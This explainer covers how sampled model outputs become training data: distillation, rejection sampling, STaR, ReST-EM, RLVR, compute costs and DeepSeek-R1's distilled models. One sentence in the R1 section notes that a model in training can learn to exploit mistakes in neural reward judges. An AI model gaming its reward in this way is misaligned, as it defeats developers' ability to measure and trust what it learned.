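# Turning inference compute into capability: distillation and synthetic reasoning traces

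## How sampled text becomes training data, and what it costs

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which developers set by training. They feed the model text, measure how badly it predicts each next piece, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. Running the finished model to answer questions is called inference, and it leaves the weights unchanged. For a long time, developers budgeted separately for training, which built the model's capability, and inference, which delivered it to users.

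The separation between training and inference weakened once developers began to train models on text that models had produced. A developer can run a model on a large set of maths or programming problems, keep the good answers, and use them to train another model or the same one. Much of this text now consists of reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer. This turns computing power spent on inference into capability in a new set of weights. How much capability it adds, and how much computing power it takes compared with heavier kinds of training, matters to anyone estimating the pace of AI progress. It also matters to governments that restrict chip exports, because some chips are much better at running models than at training them.

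### One problem, from sampling to training

Take a small problem: what is 17 × 24?

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a question, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this process is called *generation*, and it doesn't change the model's weights. Asked for 17 × 24, a decent model might produce "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408", which is a short reasoning trace ending in the answer. Because the draws are random, a second run on the same question might miscalculate 17 × 4 as 58 and give 398 as the final answer.

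A *gradient update* changes the model's weights, and the computation it uses is called gradient compute. Suppose the text so far ends in "17 × 4 =" and the model gives the correct token, "68", a probability of 0.6. The training loss at that position is the negative logarithm of this probability, −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. It would be zero if the probability were 1. A backward pass through the network computes the gradient, which is the set of slopes showing how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The training program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the model might give "68" a probability of 0.62 next time.

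*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) applies such updates to example texts. The developer trains the model to predict the correct trace token by token, summing the loss over all positions. Tokens in the intermediate steps count as much as those in the result, so the model learns to produce the working as well as the number 408.

*Rejection sampling* is one way to get example texts for training. For example, a developer samples eight attempts at 17 × 24, and a script discards those whose final number doesn't match the known answer. If four pass, the share kept is a half. The check takes little compute, but it covers only the answer, so an attempt that reads "17 × 20 = 350, 17 × 4 = 58, total 408" passes even though both multiplications are wrong.

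In real problem sets, correct answers are spread much less evenly than four out of eight per problem. Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *sGPO*, used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, to sample eight answers to each of 14,116 maths problems. All eight answers were wrong on 37.6 per cent of the problems. Rejection sampling would have kept no answers for those problems, even though the model had most to learn from them.

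One remedy is to let a stronger model do the sampling. In *distillation*, a student model learns from a teacher's outputs or scores. In trace distillation, for example, a large model writes correct traces for 17 × 24 and thousands of harder problems, and a small model goes through supervised fine-tuning on them. An older form passes on more information per token because the teacher gives a probability for each option, while plain text gives only the option chosen. *AI: It's All About Inference Now* (Gschwind, 2025) describes these probabilities as soft targets. After "17 × 4 =", the target might be 0.95 for "68", 0.03 for "58" and small amounts for the rest. On-policy distillation applies such scores to the student's own text. If the student writes "58", the teacher's low probability for that token shows where the mistake is. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities, whereas trace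 distillation needs only its text.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses no example texts. The model produces a group of complete attempts, or rollouts, an automatic check gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the update makes the tokens of successful rollouts more likely and those of failed ones less likely. In the common variant that Sudalairaj and colleagues build on, each rollout's weight is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of eight rollouts are correct, each correct one gets +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one of eight is correct, it gets about +2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, although generating it still used compute. Failed attempts at 17 × 24 therefore contribute to training in RLVR as long as other attempts in the group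 succeed, whereas rejection sampling discards them.

### Two operations per weight, or six

Two rules of thumb give the compute needed to generate text and to train on it, measured in floating-point operations (single multiplications or additions). *CWM* (2025), a technical report on an open coding model, derives both. Processing one token uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per generated token. Training on a token needs the same forward pass plus a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations because it computes gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs, for a total of about 6N operations per trained token.

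Here N is the number of active parameters. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, so *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) counts two operations per active parameter. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weights model, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 has the same architecture.

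The rules leave out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer, but at moderate lengths leaving it out makes little difference. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on texts of 4,096 tokens takes 250 billion operations per token for DeepSeek-V3, 2,448 billion for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and 394 billion for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The 6N rule gives 222 billion, 2,430 billion and 432 billion respectively, so it overestimates only the Qwen figure. The rule would be less accurate for very long reasoning traces.

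RLVR uses both inference and training compute. For each rollout token, Sudalairaj and colleagues count 2N FLOPs for generation, 2N for scoring by a frozen reference copy that limits the model's drift, and 6N for the update. The total is about 10N, or 8N for methods that drop the reference copy, so generation is about a fifth of the arithmetic, or a quarter without the reference copy. In their own estimates, Sudalairaj and colleagues use 12N to cover overheads. These counts make RLVR look like a training workload, but it looks rather different when measured by time.

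For trace distillation the balance depends on the sizes of the two models. Let a teacher with N_T active parameters generate D tokens, at a cost of 2 × N_T × D. The developer keeps a share a of them and trains a student with N_S parameters on the kept tokens for E epochs, an epoch being one pass through the data. That costs 6 × N_S × a × D × E. Dividing the first by the second, D cancels:

generation ÷ training = N_T ÷ (3 × N_S × a × E)

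Now put in a teacher with R1's 37 billion active parameters, two epochs, and a kept share of one half (an assumption, since developers seldom publish theirs). For every billion tokens that the teacher generates:

| | 32-billion student | 1.5-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to generate | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Operations to train | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| Generation ÷ training | 0.39 | 8.2 |

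For the same set of traces, training takes more compute than generation when the student has more than about 12 billion parameters, and less when it is smaller. The ratio of generation compute to training compute also depends on the share of samples kept. On hard problems, where perhaps one sample in eight survives the check, the ratio for the 32-billion-parameter student rises from 0.39 to about 1.5. Training several students on the same traces lowers the ratio, since the traces are generated only once.

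All of these set-ups use some gradient compute. Even for the 1.5-billion-parameter student, it is about a ninth of the total arithmetic. Sampled text doesn't change any model's weights until somebody trains on it, so "turning inference into capability" always takes both inference and training compute, and the useful question is in what proportion.

### Why generated tokens take longer than their arithmetic suggests

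Compute can be measured in operations or in chip time. The two measures diverge because generation usually leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle.

A chip has to move the weights from memory to its arithmetic units before it can use them. In its simplest form, Erdil's model of inference says that one step of generation takes as long as the slower of two operations, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic. The reading time is the number of bytes per weight times N, divided by memory bandwidth. The arithmetic time is 2N times the number of requests in the batch, divided by the chip's arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre chip, reads about 3.3 terabytes a second and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If it runs a 32-billion-parameter model for a single user, with each weight stored in two bytes, it takes about 19 milliseconds to read the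 64 gigabytes of weights but only about 0.06 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

Training avoids this because its text already exists. As Gschwind explains, all the tokens of a training text can go through the network in parallel, so one reading of the weights serves many tokens. The same is true of a user's prompt. In generation, however, the computer cannot start on the token after "340 +" until it has produced the "+". *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) gives figures for a DeepSeek-type model with 37 billion active parameters. The chips perform about 11 operations for each byte they fetch from memory when generating for 64 requests at once, compared with roughly 1,000 when processing prompts. By Erdil's figures, an H100 working with 8-bit numbers needs about 600 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic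 units busy.

The standard remedy is batching, or serving many requests with each reading of the weights. The break-even batch for 16-bit weights on an H100 is about 300 requests by Erdil's formula. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports that one audio-language model went from 53 tokens a second to 5,695 on a single H100 when its developers replaced a program that handled requests one at a time with a batched serving engine. Utilisation, the share of the chip's peak arithmetic that does useful work, rose from about 0.1 per cent to about 10 per cent.

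Batching helps less with attention. Each request has its own cache, where the chip stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the chip must read this cache again at every step, so memory bandwidth limits attention at any batch size. Long reasoning traces make this worse by enlarging the cache. Based on the cache sizes Zhao and colleagues list, the cache for a 10,000-token trace takes up about 5 gigabytes in Llama 3.1 405B.

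DeepSeek's models are a partial exception. Their compressed form of attention needs only about 0.7 gigabytes for the same trace, but it does more arithmetic. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) finds that this design performs over a hundred times as many operations per byte as conventional attention. It also finds that spreading the experts over many chips allows larger batches, which raise this ratio in the rest of the network. Erdil likewise expects arithmetic to become the limit for such models on long texts. Memory is therefore usually the limit, but this depends on the architecture and on how well the engineers set up the system.

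Generating training data should use chips efficiently, since nobody is waiting for the answers. *Inference Arithmetic*, an engineer's online explainer, makes this point about batch jobs in general. A live service has to keep batches small enough for users to get prompt replies, while an offline job can collect more requests into each batch and move closer to the chip's arithmetic limit. The sampling run by Sudalairaj and colleagues may be an example. They put it at 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations and approximately one GPU-hour (one chip in use for one hour). On an H100, that would be roughly 45 per cent of peak, which is high enough to suggest that the hour was rounded down.

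Published estimates assume much lower utilisation. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) convert operations into chip time by assuming 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for pre-training (the initial training on very large amounts of text) and supervised fine-tuning. They assume 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning because it involves so much inference. Their appendix instead gives 1 to 10 per cent, so the reinforcement learning figure is uncertain. Both ranges also cover reinforcement learning as a whole, including model updates, so they are only indirect evidence of utilisation during generation.

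DeepSeek's figures allow a more direct comparison between training on a token and generating one. Zhao and colleagues report that 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips trained DeepSeek-V3 on 272.8 billion tokens a day at 38.9 per cent utilisation, or about 1,540 tokens per second per chip. For generation with the same architecture on the same kind of chip, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives about 1,850 tokens per second, or about 14 per cent of peak by the 2N rule. Training on a token therefore takes three times the arithmetic of generating one but only 1.2 times the chip time. A better-tuned system narrows the gap in utilisation. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second from eight H100s, or about 2,800 per chip. At that rate, training on a token takes 1.8 times the chip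 time of generating one.

These rates change the comparison for the 32-billion-parameter student, where generation took 0.39 times as many operations as training. If the student trains as efficiently as DeepSeek-V3 did, generation takes about 0.64 times the GPU-hours of training at the LMSYS rate and 0.96 times at DeepSeek's. If generation runs at 5 per cent utilisation and training at 25, both within the ranges in Denain and Wu's main text, generation takes 1.9 times the GPU-hours of training. Generation takes more GPU-hours than training once training's utilisation is more than about 2.6 times generation's. For the 1.5-billion-parameter student, generation already took more operations than training, and the difference in utilisation widens the gap.

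This is also why RLVR can spend much of its time generating text, even though generation accounts for a quarter or less of its arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues call the rapid production of samples a critical bottleneck for reinforcement learning. For the same reason, raw arithmetic is a poor guide to how much text a stock of chips can produce. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity, measured in operations, had grown 2.6-fold.

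### Five questions for any case

To judge how much of a model's improvement came through this channel, one needs the answers to five questions:

1. How much inference did the developer spend, counting the samples that failed the check?
2. How much gradient compute followed?
3. What capability did the student gain over the same model without the sampled text?
4. Where did the teacher come from?
5. Could serving hardware, meaning chips and clusters set up to run models for users, have done the work?

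The first two need their units stated, because answers in operations and in GPU-hours can lead to opposite conclusions. The fourth is needed because the ratio above leaves out the teacher's training, which can make distillation look more efficient than it is. A student that takes little compute to distil may depend on a teacher that took a very large training run. Whether to count that run toward the student's total depends on whether the developer built the teacher for this purpose, already had it for other reasons, downloaded it, or paid a competitor for its answers.

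The fifth depends on more than arithmetic speed. Separate copies of a model can generate text without communicating once each has received its requests, as Erdil notes, while copies that train together have to combine their gradients over the network. A developer can therefore spread generation across whatever machines are free. Chip designers have also begun to build chips specifically for generation. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) describes accelerators that put more of their power budget into memory bandwidth and less into arithmetic, with the aim of generating more tokens per watt. Such a chip could generate the traces for the 32-billion-parameter student very well, but its lower arithmetic speed would slow the training run that follows, which needs 2.6 times as many operations.

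## Models trained on their own checked answers: from STaR to ReST-EM

A developer with the strongest model available has no better teacher to sample from, but it can still generate training text with the model it wants to improve if it has an external way to separate good outputs from bad ones. This idea is older than reasoning traces, and an early version was used for a board game.

### Expert iteration in Hex

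In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) used a method they called expert iteration to train a neural network to play Hex on a 9 × 9 board, without training it on human games. Hex is a two-player board game in which each player tries to connect their own pair of opposite edges with stones. The network, called the apprentice, proposes a move immediately. The expert is a tree search that simulates 10,000 continuations before each move, which makes it much slower but usually better. The apprentice learns to imitate the expert's moves, the improved apprentice then guides the next search towards promising moves, and the cycle repeats.

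A network trained on plain search won 87 of 162 games against that search, so a single evaluation of the network chose moves about as well as 10,000 simulations did. Search guided by the network won 97 per cent of games against plain search, while doubling the number of simulations in plain search gave a win rate of only 56 per cent. After more rounds of training, the program won 75.3 per cent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former Computer Olympiad champion, with both running 10,000 iterations per move.

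Producing the expert's moves took most of the running time. Each search could run separately and its result took less than a kilobyte, so the work could be spread over many machines with slow connections. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind developed independently, applied the same loop to Go with roughly 100,000 times as much computation.

### STaR and the use of the known answer

For maths questions in ordinary language, the simplest substitute for a tree search is to sample an answer and compare it with an answer key. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, did this with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They had thousands of questions with known answers, but only a handful of worked solutions to show the model as examples. Each round went as follows:

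1. The model writes one trace and one answer for every question.
2. A script keeps the traces whose answers match the key.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the script adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes a trace leading to it. Zelikman and colleagues call this rationalisation.
4. The script keeps the hinted traces that do end in the correct answer and deletes the hint, so that the training text reads as if the model had solved the problem unaided.
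5. The developers fine-tune the original GPT-J on both sets of traces, and the resulting model begins the next round.

Without the hints, the loop stalls because a question that the model never answers correctly adds nothing to the training data. The model gets better at such a question only if training on other questions helps.

On CommonsenseQA, which has 9,741 five-way multiple-choice questions for training, GPT-J scored 36.6 per cent when it saw only the worked examples. Fine-tuning it on the answers alone raised this to 60.0 per cent. STaR reached 68.8 per cent without hints and 72.5 per cent with them, close to the 73.0 per cent scored by a version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger. On GSM8K, which has 7,473 school-level word problems for training, accuracy rose from 3.1 per cent to 10.1 per cent without hints and 10.7 per cent with them. The GSM8K run without hints took 36 rounds, which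 would have produced about 269,000 traces if each round covered every training problem. Hints added traces for only 0.5 per cent of the problems.

The method needs a model that sometimes succeeds. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't begin to improve this way even on addition. The method also needs questions whose answers are hard to guess. On a five-way multiple-choice question, a worthless trace ends in the right answer about a fifth of the time, and the script keeps it when it does.

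### More samples, then more rounds

STaR took the model's single most likely trace for each question. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 per question and ran only one round in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They first fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on the human-written GSM8K solutions and sampled traces from the fine-tuned models. They then discarded traces with wrong answers or faulty calculations and kept one for each distinct list of equations. Finally, they trained the base models again on the remaining traces and the human solutions.

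This rejection-sampling fine-tuning raised accuracy from 35.9 to 41.7 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and from 43.0 to 49.1 per cent for the 13-billion one. The 33-billion model's accuracy barely changed, from 54.6 to 54.5 per cent. Its samples were already 88.7 per cent correct, but they contained only 2.78 distinct solutions per problem, compared with 5.25 for the 7-billion model. Yuan and colleagues think the larger model had memorised the training solutions. More sampling also had diminishing returns. For the 7-billion model, doubling the samples per problem from 50 to 100 raised the number of distinct solutions only from 3.94 to 5.25.

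Pooling traces from five models of different sizes worked better. Trained on the pooled data, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 49.1 per cent and the 33-billion-parameter model rose to 57.9 per cent, mostly by learning from smaller models.

Yuan and colleagues also published their compute, so this is one of the few early cases where sampling and training can be compared. Their estimates for the five models add up to about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations for generating the pooled traces, and training the 7-billion model on them took 3.0 × 10¹⁸. On Nvidia's A100 chips, generation took roughly 320 GPU-hours and training took 9. Generation therefore used about five times the operations and 35 times the chip time, although the same traces were also used to train the other models. Pre-training the 7-billion model had taken 82,000 GPU-hours. Generating the traces and training on them used about 0.4 per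 cent as many and added 13 points on GSM8K. LLaMA 2, with twice the pre-training compute at the same size, gained 5.7 points over its predecessor after ordinary fine-tuning. However, the traces covered only school arithmetic, and better pre-training helps with other tasks too.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, applied the loop to larger models and harder problems. In each round of their method, ReST-EM, the current model samples many solutions, an automatic check discards those that fail, and the developers fine-tune the original base model on the remainder. They used Google's PaLM 2 models with the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition maths problems, and the 2,342 introductory programming problems in APPS. Each round drew 32 samples per maths problem (240,000 in total) and 64 per programming problem (about 150,000). ReST-EM omits hints because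 in early tests they led to many more traces with a correct answer but wrong reasoning.

Test accuracy on MATH rose by 5.94 points for the small PaLM 2 model and 6.34 for the large one. On APPS the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. The larger model gained slightly more on both benchmarks, whereas Yuan and colleagues had found that the benefit disappeared in larger models on easier problems.

After the first round, the gains shrank or reversed. On MATH, most of the improvement came in the first round, and the large model scored 41 per cent after the second and 41.9 after the third. On APPS, the second round made test results worse even as accuracy on the training problems kept rising, which suggests overfitting to a small problem set. Still, extra rounds helped more on MATH than extra samples did. When Singh and colleagues drew three times as many samples in a single round, the model reached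 only 40.3 per cent.

### Where the new information comes from

It may seem odd that a model can learn from text it wrote itself. Without a check, on average, it can't. Write P for the probability the model gives to a particular trace. Training on that trace moves the weights along the gradient of log P. If the developer samples traces at the model's own probabilities and trains on all of them, the average movement is

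Σ P × ∇log P = Σ ∇P = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities of all possible traces add up to 1 whatever the weights are. A particular batch will push the weights about at random, but in no consistent direction. The check removes the terms for wrong answers, and what remains is a push towards traces that end correctly.

If a share p of the samples passes the check, filtering makes each passing trace 1/p times as likely in the training data as it was under the model. The check therefore adds log₂(1/p) bits of information per accepted trace, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 6.6 bits when it is 0.01 and 13.3 bits when it is 0.0001. All of this information comes from the answer key or the test program, since sampling only supplies the candidates.

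In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained two Gemma models (open models from Google) on maths solutions from Gemini 1.5 Flash without checking the answers. Training on five solutions per problem gave better results than training on 35, probably because the larger set contained more wrong solutions.

### What a hard problem costs

If each sample passes the check with probability p, each accepted trace takes 1/p samples on average. When a model learns from itself, teacher and student are the same size and the kept share is p, so the formula in the previous section gives a ratio of generation to training compute of 1/(3p) for one epoch of training.

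| Chance that one sample passes | Samples per accepted trace | Generation ÷ training, in operations | Chance of at least one pass in 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 33 | 28% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 3,333 | 0.3% |

Self-training on easy problems is mostly gradient compute. On hard ones it's almost entirely inference.

By the same arithmetic, most of the training data comes from easy problems. Suppose the developer takes 100 problems at each of the three levels and draws 32 samples per problem. On average, the easy group yields 1,600 accepted traces, the middle group 32, and the hard group 0.3, so 98 per cent of the data comes from problems the model already solves half the time. Singh and colleagues limited this imbalance by keeping at most 10 solutions per problem. In this example, that cap cuts the easy group to about 1,000 traces, which is still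 97 per cent of the total, because it doesn't add solutions to harder problems. To get an average of one accepted trace for every problem, the developer would need about 1.01 million samples, 99 per cent of them for the 100 hardest problems.

The ReST-EM results fit this. The model found correct solutions to train on for only about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH problems. The biggest improvements came on problems that the base model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, rather than on those it nearly always failed. The same reasoning helps explain why running new rounds works better than enlarging the first one. If training raises the model's chance of solving a problem from 0.01 to 0.05, the next accepted trace takes about 20 samples instead of 100.

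### A small sampler or a large one

A smaller model might produce more accepted traces with the same compute, even if it fails more often. Bansal and colleagues tested this with two Gemma 2 models, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. Because the smaller model needs a third of the operations per token, they drew 30 solutions per problem from it and 10 from the larger one. They then trained models on each set for the same number of steps.

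On MATH, the smaller model's samples solved 6 per cent more of the problems and contained 125 per cent more distinct correct solutions per problem. But among solutions with correct final answers, human raters found faulty reasoning more often in the smaller model's work, by 7 percentage points. Training on its data still gave higher accuracy than training on the larger model's data. The relative gain was 5.8 per cent for a separate 7-billion-parameter model, 2.0 per cent for the 9-billion model itself and 4.3 per cent for the 27-billion model. The last result suggests that a model can learn more from a weaker model's solutions than from its own, given a reliable check.

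This should hold as long as the 9-billion-parameter model passes more than a third as often as the 27-billion one, because under the 1/p rule the compute needed per accepted trace is proportional to the model's size divided by its pass rate. That's likely on moderately difficult problems. On problems the small model almost never solves, the larger model needs less compute per accepted trace. The comparison counts only operations and leaves out how efficiently each model uses the chips.

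When Bansal and colleagues drew equal numbers of samples from the two models, the larger model's data was better, which may be why developers had preferred strong samplers. The 27-billion-parameter model's data was also slightly better when solutions weren't checked against known answers, whether the filter was skipped or a language model judged the solutions, because a weak sampler relies on that check to remove its extra mistakes.

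### What became of these loops

By 2025, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) had taken over the main role of these methods. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the dominant way to train reasoning models after pre-training. RLVR uses the same kind of check, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it joins data generation and training in a single loop. ReST-EM samples a whole dataset from a fixed model before training on it, while RLVR updates the model after every batch of rollouts and samples the next batch from the new version. RLVR still depends on a checker, and *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls it fundamentally constrained to verifiable tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming.

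Rejection sampling is still used to prepare training data. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) reports that it is widely used in maths training, often with a stronger model such as GPT-4 generating the samples. DeepSeek used it as one stage in building R1.

In ReST-EM, the sampling model stays fixed for a whole round, so a serving cluster anywhere could generate the 240,000 solutions and send back the text. Singh and colleagues used the public interfaces of Google's cloud service. In RLVR, the machines that generate rollouts need new weights throughout the run, which ties them more closely to the training machines.

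### Whether the loops teach anything new

All these methods reward solutions that the model has already produced, so they may only make its existing abilities more reliable. The dispute over this has centred on RLVR and on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 also counts problems that the model solves only rarely.

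Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after RLVR on maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models were ahead when k was small, but as k grew, the base models caught up and overtook them. One run used Qwen2.5-7B and 2,000 competition-level maths problems, with another 821 held back for testing:

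| | Before RLVR | After 150 steps | After 450 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems, pass@1 | 9.9% | 26.1% | 42.5% |
| Training problems, pass@256 | 67.2% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| Test problems, pass@1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 28.3% |
| Test problems, pass@256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on the training problems quadrupled while the range of solvable problems shrank slightly. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 with enough attempts. Its RLVR-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions the base model could already reach, but adds no new kinds of reasoning. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k they tested.

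In the 2023 ReST-EM experiments, by contrast, the large PaLM 2 model improved at every value of k that Singh and colleagues measured, with the largest gain at k = 1. Training on checked answers therefore does not always cause the narrowing.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object to the measure because a base model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer through bad reasoning. They therefore counted an attempt only if a second language model also judged its reasoning correct. By this standard, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RLVR beat its base model at every k up to 1,024.

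They also argue theoretically that RLVR favours sound reasoning even though it checks only answers. Suppose 30 per cent of a model's traces contain sound reasoning, and that sound traces reach the right answer 90 per cent of the time and faulty ones 20 per cent. The average reward is then 0.41, and the usual RLVR weighting gives sound traces about +1.0 on average and faulty ones about −0.43.

The argument holds on average, but a faulty trace that happens to reach the right answer still gets a positive weight. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding answers alone does not ensure that a trace supports its conclusion or that the model's answer depends on the trace. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain everything Yue and colleagues saw. They read solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved, and found at least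 one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems from the base model and 23 of 25 from the trained one. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

Another reply is that the early RLVR runs were too short and too narrow. Wen and colleagues attribute this view to the developers of ProRL, a recipe for much longer training, who reported new reasoning patterns but also some loss in pass@k. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested ProRL models question by question, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each. The second version of ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. When a model succeeds about once in several thousand attempts, chance can determine whether a question counts as solved, but chance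 alone is unlikely to produce more than three times as many losses as gains. Losses exceeded gains for all eight trained models, though only narrowly in the larger ones.

Wu and colleagues also show that ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles from 12 to 96 per cent, although both the original and trained models solved every puzzle given 2,048 attempts. A user with no answer key can't pick the right answer out of 2,048, so for that user the higher pass@1 amounts to a new capability.

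They also point out that a language model gives some probability to every possible text, so no correct solution is strictly outside its range. The reasoning boundary that Yue and colleagues describe therefore depends on how many samples one is willing to draw. If training raised the chance of success on a problem from one in a billion to one in a hundred, it would in practice have created an ability. Getting the first success is the hard part. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) observes that standard RLVR gets no reward to learn from on the problems that most need new reasoning, and proposes a graded sequence of problems to get past this.

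The Hex program had a better way to find its first successes. Its search tried every legal move at least once, including moves the apprentice rated poorly, so it could discover play the apprentice would not have produced. Later apprentices comfortably beat the experts of earlier rounds. Yue and colleagues suggest that such discoveries are much harder to make with text, because there are vastly more possibilities and most departures from what the model tends to write are nonsense.

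*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can reach the same result another way, by improving the small steps that make up long solutions. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 60 per cent of the time, it solves the whole problem in about 0.6 per cent of attempts. Practice on easier problems might raise its accuracy on each step to 95 per cent. The model would then solve the whole problem in about 60 per cent of attempts, and would need fewer than two samples on average to produce an accepted trace, down from 165.

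## DeepSeek-R1 and its six distilled models

A model that almost never solves a problem learns little from its own checked answers, but it can learn from the traces of a stronger model that does solve it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, and six much smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 samples produced while developing R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method. *Nature* published a revised version later that year with a supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, that added details of the training data and a table of costs.

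### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, the pre-trained version of DeepSeek-V3. It first trained this model using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), without any worked solutions. The problems covered maths (26,000), programming (17,000), science (22,000) and logic (15,000). A script rewarded the model for correct answers, for programs that passed their tests, and for putting its working between two markers. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks as judges at this stage because a model in training can learn to exploit their mistakes.

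The result, after about 10,000 training steps, was R1-Zero. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent (77.9 per cent in the supplement). Its traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it often went back to check earlier steps. But the traces were hard to read and switched between languages. DeepSeek therefore used R1-Zero as a source of text for a second model, which it built in four stages:

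1. DeepSeek sampled several R1-Zero traces for each of a few thousand problems and kept those that were correct and readable. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote them in a more natural style, and human annotators checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on this "cold-start" data.
2. It applied RLVR to the fine-tuned model, with an extra reward for keeping each trace in one language.
3. It sampled many new traces from the stage-two model, kept the correct ones, added general data such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned V3-Base again on the whole set.
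4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning. Scripts still scored the problems with definite answers, while reward models trained on preferences scored general conversation.

In the third stage, DeepSeek went back to the original V3-Base weights and fine-tuned them on samples from the second-stage model, carrying over only text from the reinforcement learning. R1 is therefore partly a distilled model itself, with a teacher of its own size. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems, R1-Zero solved 17.1 per cent, and the models from the four stages solved 23.2, 30.4, 33.2 and 34.4 per cent. The third-stage model did slightly better on these than the second-stage model, and the two were about level on medium problems. The third stage also added general data that included some software engineering, which may explain part of the gain.

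### The 800,000 samples

The stage-three data consists of roughly 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others. The supplement gives exact counts and average lengths, from which the share of tokens follows:

| Domain | Samples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Programming | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
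| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 | |

That makes about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek had pre-trained V3-Base.

DeepSeek chose the reasoning samples by rejection sampling. When a script couldn't check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference solution. DeepSeek also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. For the general samples, it reused part of the data it had prepared for DeepSeek-V3, and for some tasks V3 wrote a trace before answering.

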